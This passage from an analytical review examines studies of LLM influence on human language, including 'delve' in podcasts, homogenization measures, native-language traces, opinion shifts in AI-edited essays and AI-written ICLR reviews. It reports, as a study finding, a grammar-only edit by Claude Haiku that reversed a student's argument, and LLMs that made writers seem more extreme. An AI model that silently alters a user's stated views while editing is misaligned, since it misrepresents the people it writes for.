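The two studies disagree on some other words. "Crucial" became 25% less frequent in the smaller study, a significant decline, while Yakura and colleagues count it among the 12 clearest increases. One possible reason is that a word that becomes rarer can still show an increase relative to its synthetic control, if the control predicts a steeper decline. The periods also differ, since the main analysis by Yakura and colleagues ends in May 2024 and the smaller study includes episodes from 2025.

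The mix of podcasts in the smaller study also changed, despite the equal numbers of episodes. Lex Fridman's interviews supplied about 21% of the words in the first period and 31% in the second, because the later episodes were longer. A few marker words could have risen just because his guests made up more of the sample. "Align", one of the five words with a significant rise, may also have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values.

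### Other ways for "delve" to enter a podcast

A spontaneous episode can still contain a scripted passage. Yakura and colleagues used a classifier that judged 12.5 minutes from the middle of each episode, but they measured the share of whole episodes that contain a word. One "delve" in a scripted introduction therefore counts as much as one in conversation, and ChatGPT might write a line like "today we delve into" for a host.

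Suppose that 3% of episodes normally contain "delve". If ChatGPT writes the introductions to 5% of episodes, and 30% of those episodes then contain the word, the overall share is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 30%, or 4.35%. That is a 45% rise, about as large as the one in science and technology podcasts, with no change in how people talk. These numbers are invented, but not absurd. Counting only words from the conversational part of each episode would test whether AI-written introductions explain the rise. Anderson and colleagues had a similar problem with advertisements and prepared questions, which were hard to remove automatically, but they estimate that such passages were only a small part of each episode.

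Speakers may also have AI-written notes in front of them. A guest who glances at a ChatGPT summary will still hesitate and say "um", so a test based on hesitations won't detect the notes. The picture experiment shows that people can reuse a chatbot's words without notes, but it doesn't show how often podcast guests do so.

Some speakers may have picked up "delve" from colleagues or articles without ever using ChatGPT. Even if LLMs were the original source, the word's rise would then be weak evidence of how chatbots affect their own users. In a simulation of 2,000 speakers by Yakura and colleagues, one source that never changes its word influences even people who have no contact with it. The simulation assumes that people copy their neighbors, so it shows only that such spread is possible. Anderson and colleagues point out that finding out how the word actually spread would require following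 speakers for years and recording how much AI text they encounter.

Fashion fits the evidence less well, because it would have to start around ChatGPT's release and involve the words that ChatGPT favors most. Still, Anderson and colleagues note that expressions such as "touch base" and "awesome" spread quickly in the 2000s without AI, and that many marker words were already becoming more common before 2022. An LLM could have amplified a fashion that already existed.

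Changes in topic can produce equally large shifts. When Yakura and colleagues searched the whole vocabulary of science and technology podcasts, regardless of GPT scores, the words that declined most steeply were "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". "GPU" and "Python" rose with interest in machine learning, although ChatGPT doesn't particularly favor them. "Delve" was becoming a topic by spring 2024, near the end of the period with the 44% gap, so podcasters talking about ChatGPT's use of the word may have added to the count.

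The choice of control words matters for the same reason. "Dose" makes up a fifth of the synthetic control for "delve", and podcasters probably said it less as they stopped discussing vaccines. If that made "dose" 30% rarer, the synthetic control would fall by about 7%, and a true rise of 34% in "delve" would look like 44%.

Yakura and colleagues tested whether their result depended on such choices. In one version, they spread the weight over all 100 control words by how closely each word's earlier path matched that of "delve". The gap remained, with a *p*-value of 0.04. When they stopped excluding synonyms and words that ChatGPT favors or avoids, the *p*-value was 0.05. The rise therefore doesn't depend on "dose", but its size is less certain than its direction.

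### What the fall of "delve" shows

The first version of Yakura and colleagues' paper suggested that AI's influence was becoming "irreversibly embedded" in human culture. The 2026 version reports that use of "delve" dropped sharply after the media began discussing the word, and fell below its level before ChatGPT.

The evidence that the use of "delve" fell below what would have happened without ChatGPT is weaker. In science and technology podcasts, it was 15% below its synthetic control by early 2026, but the interval includes zero. Only the sample of all categories shows a clear shortfall, and that sample had shown no clear rise earlier. By early 2026, the synthetic control was also more than three years past the data used to build it. The safest conclusion is that the rise in science and technology podcasts has disappeared.

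Speakers may have started avoiding "delve" because it sounded like AI, as writers appear to have done. They also had fewer chances to pick it up, because newer OpenAI models used it less. In arXiv abstracts edited by these models, GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of finding "delve" by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5, released in August 2025, made the word slightly rarer than in the original abstracts.

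The decline in "delve" seems to have started because people were avoiding the word, since even GPT-4o still strongly favored it when they began mocking it. The change in models may have helped keep its use low. If people avoid the word, AI is still affecting how they speak, but in the opposite direction. The habit depended on constant exposure if they instead stopped saying the word because they no longer saw it. In either case, the extra use lasted only a few years.

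But "delve" is a poor guide to the other words because it became notorious, whereas few people would avoid saying "surpass" for fear of sounding like a chatbot. Yakura and colleagues report that only some of the words they studied have since declined in use. In the sample that Anderson and colleagues collected, "surpass" and "boast" were still about 2.4 times as frequent in 2023–2025 as before 2022, though an average over three years could hide a late decline. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of ChatGPT's signature words, so podcasts from the next few years may show whether speakers keep using the less famous ones when they see them less often in AI text.

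## Measuring whether writing has become more alike

If podcasters and authors all start using "surpass", their language as a whole may still be as varied as before. To find out whether writing has homogenized, meaning that a set of texts has become less varied, researchers have to compare texts with each other. They usually measure one of four things, which can move in opposite directions: the range of words within each text, how similar texts are in meaning, how similar they are in style, or how well a program can guess something about the author, such as their native language.

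### Richer texts that are more alike

The simplest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer, because writers start repeating themselves, so researchers use measures that allow for length:

- MATTR (moving-average type-token ratio) slides a window of, say, 50 words through the text and averages the ratio over all positions.
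- MTLD (measure of textual lexical diversity) counts how many words go by before the ratio drops below 0.72, then starts again. The score is the average length of these stretches.
- The Maas index corrects for length with logarithms. A lower score means more variety.

All three describe one text at a time, and counts of vocabulary can rise even as texts become more alike. Suppose one hotel guest writes "good bed, good food, good view" and another writes "busy bar, busy street, busy lobby". Each review has four distinct words out of six, a ratio of 0.67, and the two share no words. An LLM then rewrites them as "comfortable bed, memorable food, vibrant atmosphere" and "lively bar, memorable street, vibrant atmosphere". Each review now has a ratio of 1, the highest possible, but the two share three words. Their combined vocabulary has also grown, from eight words to nine.

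This is a problem for studies that use vocabulary scores to look for homogenization. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 33,000 online news articles from 2018 with about 29,000 from 2024. It also split each year's articles in half and compared the halves, to see how much the scores vary when no time has passed.

| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Change | Difference between halves of one year |
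|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR | 0.8801 | 0.8812 | +0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Maas | 0.01469 | 0.01482 | +0.00013 | 0.00016 |
| MTLD | 214 | 255 | +40 | 5 |
| Marker words, share of text | 0.230% | 0.347% | +0.117 points | 0.016 points |

Marker words became about 50% more common, but the articles show no loss of variety. MATTR and Maas changed little, by about as much as they differ between halves of the same year, and MTLD rose 19%. Part of that rise may come from longer articles. After the researchers removed common words such as "the", the average article had about 286 words in 2018 and 326 in 2024, an increase of 14%. An article of that length contains little more than one MTLD stretch, so its length could affect the score. Fitterer and colleagues doubt that such measures can reveal a loss of variety across a large collection of texts.

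Research papers on language processing show a small loss of variety. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compared 20,259 papers from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. Passages from the later papers had a less varied vocabulary on Simpson's D, which reflects how likely two randomly chosen words are to differ. However, the pattern was "not entirely consistent" across measures. Together, 24 features of style explained only 5.6% of the variation between the two periods. When Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022, the same features explained 29% of the variation between the originals and the edited versions. The difference between the two periods could be smaller because LLMs had edited only some of the later papers.

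In their study of the CHI conference, Kosch and colleagues also measured how much phrasing papers share, which tests convergence more directly. Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause, and by 2026 it had returned to its historical level. Vocabulary within the papers grew more varied over the same years.

### What the cosine between two texts measures

To compare meanings, researchers use a program called an encoder, which turns each text into a long list of numbers known as an embedding. An embedding works like an arrow, and texts on related subjects should point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For *n* texts, the usual measure of homogeneity is

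average similarity = sum of the cosines of all pairs / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

This average depends partly on the length of the texts, so it can change even when people's ideas have not. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined a result from Liu's earlier work, in which comments by conservative Reddit users had seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, with similarity rising 0.0081 relative to its previous trend. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 long comments to different lengths and found an average similarity of 0.904 at 10 words and 0.968 at 150 words. That difference is about eight times as large as the supposed effect of ChatGPT.

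The conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments scored as less alike, so similarity fell until 2022 and then leveled off. Extending the earlier decline in a straight line predicted a further fall, so the level scores after 2022 looked like convergence. To check this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and any political group. The scrambled data still reproduced 81% of the difference Liu had found between conservative and liberal users.

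On two technical question-and-answer sites in the Stack Exchange network, the same measure produced a false convergence for the opposite reason, because answers grew longer after ChatGPT's release. The effect of length depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu tried three, including two designed to compare sentences. The length of Reddit comments barely affected one of those two but strongly affected the other. Liu and Shu also reviewed 31 studies of homogenization, 12 of which compared different periods. They could not confirm that any of the 12 had corrected its similarity scores for length.

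News can also make texts more similar. Across 30 major US political events, Reddit comments became more alike during the week of the event and the week after, but the effect had gone by the sixth week. People were discussing the same event, though they may not have been writing about it in the same way. Cosine similarity can also be high for two texts that argue opposite sides of a question, so a rise in average similarity doesn't establish that viewpoints have narrowed.

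Style needs a separate measure, because it can converge while meaning doesn't. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by LLMs on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was almost identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for LLMs. The average distance in style, measured with an encoder trained to recognize style, was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for LLMs.

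*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found a similar split in 61,565 finished programs that people submitted to contests on the data-science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, including among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, but the approaches to the problems showed no significant convergence. One example is the arbitrary starting number that many such programs need for their random choices. Programmers have long favored 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set this number, about 42% used 42 when ChatGPT came out, and 92% did in May 2026.

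Burtch suggests that only details such as variable names converge, because contestants leave those to the AI but choose the method themselves. This is plausible, but the evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than it looks. The monthly change in distance was −0.0017 for wording and −0.0007 for approach, but the 95% interval for approach (−0.0021 to 0.0006) includes the value for wording. Contests with more AI-assisted code also had somewhat more similar approaches, an effect about half as large as the one for wording.

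### Thirty-three months of new websites

The broadest test of whether the web is converging is the Internet Archive study by Dolezal and colleagues, which found an AI share of about 35% among new sites in mid-2025. For each of 33 monthly samples, they calculated the average similarity in meaning between pages. Pairs of AI pages had an average cosine similarity of 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 for pairs of other pages. Months with more AI text also tended to have higher average similarity in meaning, with a correlation of 0.47 (*p* = 0.004). The correlation between the amount of AI text and similarity in style was 0.24, which was not significant (*p* = 0.17).

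Dolezal and colleagues treat the result for meaning as confirmation that AI text is shrinking the range of ideas online. But the AI share rose through most of the period, and anything else that rose would correlate with it. Suppose the AI share has a correlation of 0.95 with the calendar, and average similarity has a correlation of 0.5 with the calendar for some unrelated reason. If the two have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be

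0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

The study found almost exactly that. The researchers didn't remove the trends before correlating the two series, and with only four months of data from before ChatGPT, they couldn't check whether similarity was already rising. They could address the first problem by correlating the month-to-month changes instead of the levels, and the second by extending the samples back to 2015 or earlier, since the Internet Archive holds pages from those years.

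The 33% gap between AI pages and other pages doesn't depend on trends, but it may depend on subject matter. AI text is most common on commercial sites, and two pages that sell something are probably more alike than a sales page and a diary, whoever wrote them. The essays people and LLMs wrote in *emb-diversity* avoid this problem because they covered the same topics, and the difference in meaning almost disappeared. Page length could also contribute to the gap, since Dolezal and colleagues set a minimum length but didn't otherwise control for it.

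The result for style is inconclusive. The study measured style by how many three-character sequences two pages share, and English texts share sequences such as "the" and "ing" whatever their style. If the months are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the style correlation runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, and the one for meaning from about 0.15 to 0.70. The intervals overlap too much to show that meaning converged and style didn't. In a survey for the same study, 83% of American adults leaned towards agreeing that distinct writing styles are disappearing online, and the test on websites is too weak to show that they are wrong.

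### The mixing effect

If AI pages really are more alike, average similarity can rise, as the frequency of "delve" can, without any change in how people write. If a share *a* of the pages is AI-assisted, a random pair consists of two AI pages with probability *a*², one of each kind with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and two human pages with probability (1 − *a*)². The average similarity is therefore

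*a*² × (AI pairs) + 2*a*(1 − *a*) × (mixed pairs) + (1 − *a*)² × (human pairs)

Dolezal and colleagues don't report a figure for mixed pairs. If they are as similar as human pairs, at 0.0526, then an AI share of 35% gives

0.1225 × 0.0701 + 0.8775 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.0547

This is 4% above 0.0526. The rise is much smaller than 33% because only about one pair in eight consists of two AI pages.

The result depends on how similar we assume mixed pairs are, since they make up 45.5% of all pairs. Their average similarity can't be much higher than 0.061, because in a large sample the average similarity within a group is the squared length of the group's average arrow, and the average for mixed pairs can't exceed the product of the two average arrows' lengths. At that limit, the overall average would rise by 11%. But if AI pages resemble each other and differ from human pages, with a cosine of 0.045 for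 mixed pairs, the overall average would fall by 2.5%, and the web as a whole would look more varied even though a third of it had become more uniform.

The mixing effect is a real change in what readers find online. To test whether people themselves also write more alike, researchers could track the similarity of pairs of human-written pages alone from month to month. The test would still depend on the detector, because any AI pages it missed would count as human.

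Following the same people over time avoids some of this difficulty. Doshi and Li searched Discord users' messages for patterns that a recent language model predicts well but their model of pre-2022 text predicts poorly. About 18% of the users moved clearly towards these patterns, 21% stayed distant from them or moved away, and 41% changed moderately while talking more about AI. The rest fitted no group. On average, the AI-like patterns became 23% stronger by mid-2023, then fell 18% from their peak. An average rise can therefore hide users moving in different directions, though Doshi and Li can't tell whether any particular user wrote with an LLM.

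### A narrower range of styles

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of stylistic variety. It covers more than 880,000 texts from 2018 onwards, drawn from Reddit stories, local news on the site Patch, and arXiv abstracts on language processing and computer vision. The study scored each text for the complexity of its writing and tracked the variance of the scores, or how widely they were spread, over time.

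The variance declined after ChatGPT's release in arXiv abstracts, Reddit stories and news articles, but the evidence that LLMs caused the decline differs among them. In arXiv abstracts, the variance was already falling before the release, and it fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. In Reddit stories, a clear decline began only after the release. In news articles, the variance dropped suddenly at the release, which is hard to attribute to AI because few contributors could have changed how they wrote so quickly.

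Sourati and colleagues also tested whether earlier levels of AI writing helped to predict the variance better than the variance's own earlier values did alone. AI writing levels helped for arXiv and Reddit but not for Patch. The Reddit test used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating about 40 coefficients from 63 months of data, and a model with that many coefficients for so few months can easily fit noise.

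Their experiment is better evidence that LLM editing can narrow style. They had three LLMs rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. The variance usually fell by about a fifth to a half, but it rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though this increase was not statistically significant. The researchers say the rewritten texts kept their meaning because 87% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated texts would be with the same encoder.

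The effect on a whole collection is much smaller than the effect on the rewritten texts. If LLMs rewrite 20% of abstracts and reduce the variance in complexity among those by 30%, the total variance falls by 6%, as long as the average complexity stays the same. If the rewritten abstracts are also more complex on average, the gap between them and the rest adds some variance back.

Rewriting also made authors' traits harder to guess. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group, personality and political affiliation from people's writing. On rewritten texts, a standard accuracy score fell by about six percentage points on average. For age group it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from guessing. But the classifiers were trained only on original texts, so part of the drop may have come from unfamiliar prose. Retraining them on rewritten texts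 would show how much information about the author the rewriting had removed.

### Traces of a native language

People who write in a second language often carry over habits from their first. For example, Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no words for "a" and "the", and their speakers tend to use these words less often in English. If a classifier becomes less accurate over time at identifying authors' native languages from their English, their English has probably become more alike.

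In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) tested whether writing has become more alike, using abstracts of language-processing papers by writers from eight groups, including American and British English speakers. They trained two classifiers on older arXiv abstracts to identify a writer's group, then tested them on 50 papers per group from each of three periods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

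| Classifier built on | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 72.8% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Gemma 3 | 71.8% | 62.8% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, around the time Google and others introduced much more fluent machine translation. The later decline was not significant with either classifier. But each period has only 400 papers, so the difference between 65.0% and 63.3% is about seven papers. The margin of error on that difference is roughly plus or minus 6.6 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no further decline or with one as large as the first. Researchers who compared only the last two periods could easily have attributed the whole trend to LLMs, or missed it.

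The changes also differed between groups. Qwen3's score, which reflects both missed papers and false guesses, fell from 0.758 to 0.553 and then 0.462 for Japanese authors, but was almost the same in the last period as in the first for Chinese authors. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese LLMs that edit differently, but they have no data on which tools the authors used. They also had to infer native languages from names and workplaces, and where they had fewer than 50 papers, they repeated some.

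LLM rewriting weakens these traces. After GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts from before 2016, the Qwen3 classifier's average score fell from 0.726 to 0.462, well below its score of 0.620 on real abstracts from 2023–2025. This drop is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, since not all authors run their whole abstract through an LLM.

### When convergence means better access

Writers may never have wanted some of the variety that disappears. A Korean scientist who leaves out "the" is usually not making a stylistic choice, and reviewers may judge the paper more harshly for it. If an LLM adds the missing words, the scientist's English becomes more like everyone else's, and readers can concentrate on the research. In Miletić and Falk's pilot study, 20 specialists compared original passages with versions revised by GPT-3.5, and on average found the revised versions clearer and more engaging. The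 convergence of non-native usage in biomedical papers, described earlier, may be partly a gain of this kind.

Overall variance in writing can fall because the averages of different groups converge or because individual writers lose their distinct styles, and the total alone doesn't show which happened. Suppose native and non-native writers are equally numerous, their average complexity scores are 12 and 8, and the variance within each group is 5. The difference between the groups adds 4, for a total of 9. If LLMs raise the non-native average to 12 and change nothing else, the total falls to 5, a drop of 44%, although neither group has become more uniform. If the averages instead stay the same and the variance within each group falls from 5 to 1, the total is also 5, but writers within each group have become much more alike. Researchers could separate the two cases by reporting the variance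 within and between groups, which requires knowing the writers' backgrounds.

The language-processing abstracts contain signs of both. Chinese and Korean authors began to use more subordinate clauses, which brought them closer to European authors. French, German and Italian authors began to use "a" and "the" less often, which brought them closer to the East Asian authors. Better access to standard English doesn't explain that second change. It also doesn't explain why British English became harder to recognize. Gemma 3's score fell from 0.565 to 0.235, and most of the misclassified papers were labeled American. British authors already wrote fluent English, so if LLMs contributed to that decline, these authors lost a regional variety without gaining better access to standard English.

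## Measuring change in the opinions that texts express

To find out whether AI changes the positions argued in texts, researchers have to measure expressed opinion, which is the view stated in a text and may not be the author's own. Cosine similarity isn't enough because it doesn't show which side a text takes.

Researchers usually measure expressed opinion in one of four ways, all of which can register a change of tone as a change of view.

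| Measure | What it records | How tone can pass for view |
|---|---|---|
| Stance label | Whether a person or an LLM judges the text to be for, against or neutral | A polite nod to the other side makes a firm opinion look neutral |
| Sentiment or slant score | How many words come from a list, such as positive words or one party's phrases | Writing "drawback" instead of "danger" makes the same objection look milder |
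| Reasons given | Which arguments or criteria the text mentions | A statistic replaces a personal story, but the conclusion stays the same |
| Human ratings | Where readers place the author on a scale | Readers take a confident sentence for an extreme opinion |

The labeling tool therefore needs testing on old text too. Suppose 20% of authors are neutral both before and after LLMs arrive, and the tool labels all of them correctly, but it mislabels as neutral 5% of plainly worded opinions and 20% of opinions that an LLM has polished. If LLMs polish every later text, the measured neutral share rises from 24% to 36%, although no author's position has changed. Researchers could estimate these error rates by taking texts from before 2022 whose authors had recorded their position, having an LLM polish the wording, and running the tool on both versions.

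### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 participants to write without AI and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o mini, which participants could use however they liked. Of the 55 with access, 28 had the LLM write little or none of their essay. The other 27, the heavy users, generally had it write 40% or more.

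GPT-4o then labeled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the group without AI. For example, if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

However, the study randomized only access to the LLM, and participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may be more likely to have an LLM write their essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The randomized comparison is between all 55 people with access and the 45 without. If the light users were neutral as often as the group without AI, the increase across all 55 would be 27/55 × 68.9%, or about 34%. In the example, the share of neutral essays would rise from 30% to 40%, with a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points, so the difference could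 easily be due to chance.

The LLM may still have made some essays more neutral. When one participant asked GPT-4o mini how money leads to happiness, its answer began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". Pasting in an answer like that would probably make an essay neutral. But tone may also have affected the labels. Essays written with the LLM had about half as many pronouns, and GPT-4o may be more likely to label an essay neutral if it lacks phrases like "I think".

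Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the LLM-generated essays "fail to convey users' actual opinions". The experiment can't establish this, because the researchers didn't ask participants for their own answer before they started writing. Heavy users did say that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as everyone else was with theirs.

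### The human revision as a control

The second study by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids the problem of self-selection by using ArgRewrite-v2, the collection of student essays from before ChatGPT. In 2021, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. For any measure of the text, they could then calculate

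effect of AI editing = score of the AI revision − score of the student's revision

The strongest use of old text is to compare a student's revision of a draft with an LLM's revision of the same draft. The student's revision shows what became of the draft without an LLM, so researchers don't have to estimate the counterfactual by projecting a trend. Both revisions start from the same first draft, by the same author on the same topic, with the same comments. Researchers can also repeat the comparison with next year's models by giving them the same drafts.

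However, it answers a narrower question than a projection does. It shows how an LLM changes a draft, but not how often people ask for such edits or how many they accept. Nobody reviewed the AI revisions here, and a student might have rejected some of the changes.

The students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the LLMs used 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. They also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative words. Subtracting negative words from positive ones would hide much of that change, and neither count measures whether an essay switched to the opposite position.

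Some of the edits did change the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. It also deleted "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues say the LLMs pushed essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but they base this on examples and don't count how many of the 86 essays moved that way. Readers could count them by marking which side each version takes, without knowing who revised it.

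Measured by embeddings, the AI revisions moved further from the drafts than the students' revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. The distance depended on the instruction. Abdulhai and colleagues report large shifts even for "minimal" edits, but the prompt they list for these is "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Asking for grammar corrections is a fairer test of light editing. Without the expert's comments, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved essays by 0.039 and 0.051 when correcting grammar, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt.

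Adding the expert's comments to the grammar instruction roughly tripled the shift, as measured with a different encoder. This is what one would expect, since many of the comments were about content. The shift behind the claim that LLMs alter meaning even when asked only to fix grammar is therefore partly due to those comments.

### AI-written peer reviews

For their third study, Abdulhai and colleagues used real peer reviews from the machine-learning conference ICLR. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, had run his company's detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, report that it flagged 15,899 of 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. The mixture method that Liang and colleagues first used on reviews estimates the AI-generated share of the text rather than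 of the reviews, so its figures for earlier conferences aren't directly comparable.

Abdulhai and colleagues say ICLR banned AI-generated reviews. A ban would give reviewers a strong reason to hide their use of AI and check the text carefully. But ICLR (2025) said publicly that reviewers who use an LLM must disclose it and are responsible for what it writes.

The study compares about 9,000 pairs of reviews, each pair consisting of one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by an LLM for the same paper. Differences in paper quality therefore can't explain why the LLM-written reviews gave higher scores. But reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and those who let an LLM write their review may be more lenient or less expert than the rest.

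The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human ones 4.13. The gap is 0.3 points, or 7%, not "a full point" as the paper's abstract states. ICLR scores go up in steps of two, so a gap of this size would result if about one in seven of these reviewers had chosen the next score up.

That score may not have come from the LLM. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), LLMs reviewed ICLR 2026 papers by themselves. GPT-5's scores averaged 6.8, and Llama's and Qwen's each averaged 7.9, while human reviewers' scores averaged 4.3. If reviewers had copied such scores from LLMs, the average for AI-written reviews would be far above 4.43. Many reviewers probably chose the score themselves and had an LLM write the text.

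The text differs more than the scores do. GPT-4o extracted up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The table shows the published figures converted to shares of reviews.

| Point in the review | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: clarity | 17% | 12% |
| Strength: novelty | 17% | 16% |
| Strength: practical application | 6% | 10% |
| Weakness: clarity | 14% | 6% |
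| Weakness: writing and presentation | 12% | 4% |
| Weakness: generalization | 11% | 18% |
| Weakness: scalability | 3% | 7% |

Abdulhai and colleagues write that LLMs have begun to change the criteria researchers use. The data show a change in the criteria that reviews mention, which may differ from the criteria reviewers use. A reviewer who struggled with a badly written paper may submit an LLM's review that doesn't mention the writing, because the writing didn't hinder the LLM. The effect across all reviews is also modest. If 21% of reviews are AI-written and the rest are like the human-written ones, the share of reviews that criticize clarity falls from about 14% to 12%.

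Reviews from before ChatGPT are still online and would show how much these criteria were already shifting from year to year. Researchers could also have an LLM polish old reviews and then run GPT-4o on both versions. If complaints about clarity disappeared in the polished versions, some of the difference in the table could come from softer wording.

Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI-written reviews predict acceptance. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. This gap may be partly because most papers have more human reviews than AI-written ones, and averaging more scores gives a more reliable result. The conference's decision-makers may also have given less weight to reviews that looked AI-written.

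A randomized experiment at another large machine-learning conference, ICML 2026, controls for who chooses to use AI. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) took papers whose authors allowed reviewers limited help from LLMs and randomly moved 10% of them to a rule that banned LLMs. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 without it. Acceptance rates were also nearly identical.

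The experiment could have missed an effect of AI on scores, because many reviewers ignored the ban. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classified 59% as human-written under the ban and 37% under the looser rule, so the ban changed AI use in only about 22% of reviews. Suppose AI involvement raises a review's score by 0.15 points, the same fraction of the scale as the gap at ICLR. The average scores under the two rules would then differ by only 0.03 points, which is within the experiment's margin of error of about 0.04. Even the looser rule allowed reviewers to use LLMs only for understanding papers and polishing text, not for judging the work.

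Better evidence may come from ICLR's 2027 conference, which is collecting reviewers' own unpolished reviews as well as the versions they polish with AI. If researchers get access to both, they could compare them in much the same way as the student essays.

### How readers see people who write with AI

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run in the UK. Altogether, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about political proposals and 11,091 readers rated them. Another 8,798 readers took part in tests of trust and persuasion.

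In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. Writers could edit this paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases.

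As with the student essays, each AI-assisted text can be compared with one the same person wrote without AI, though these writers had been exposed to AI prose for more than two years. Readers, who weren't told about any AI, judged writers to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident when their paragraphs were AI-assisted. They also rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. With AI assistance, the writers also seemed less angry and more optimistic.

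Differences in the tasks and measures may explain why this looks like the opposite of the neutral essays about money and happiness. GPT-4o mini often had only an open question to answer, whereas the LLMs in the British study had the writer's position to work from. And an essay that confidently explains both sides would get a neutral label from GPT-4o, but readers might still find its author opinionated.

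Readers' ratings of extremity also partly reflect tone. Writers who seemed more extreme tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). Röttger and colleagues tried to reduce the extremity by having the LLM write several versions and using a trained model to pick the one it predicted would seem closest in extremity to the writer's own text. This cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it removed more than a quarter of the gains in confidence and clarity. Writers then preferred the AI version 49% of the time, down from 59%. Instructing the LLM to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect.

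To test whether AI made timid writers' real opinions easier to see, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions. AI assistance made the impressions less accurate, mainly by distorting how firmly the writers seemed to hold their views. This doesn't show that the paragraphs argued for different policies.

Writers objected to some of these effects. On a scale where 100 meant full acceptance, they rated AI making their writing clearer at 81, but AI making their politics seem more extreme at only 35. Yet when the researchers told another 499 writers that AI tends to have such effects, those writers edited the AI text about as often as writers who weren't told, and were about as likely to prefer it.

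These impressions also affected how readers behaved. In a game with a 20-pence stake, readers entrusted about 1.6 pence more to authors of AI-assisted paragraphs. Those paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale. Both effects were larger where AI had changed the impression of the writer most. There was no significant difference in persuasion where AI had changed that impression little.

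### Speeches, columns and comments over time

All of these studies compare human and AI-assisted texts from the same period or based on the same draft. There is little evidence on whether the opinions in public writing have changed since ChatGPT's release.

Most work on political speeches compares real speeches with generated ones, as *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) does. A before-and-after study would also have to account for changes in how politicians argue that have political causes. *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough* (2026) describes one such change.

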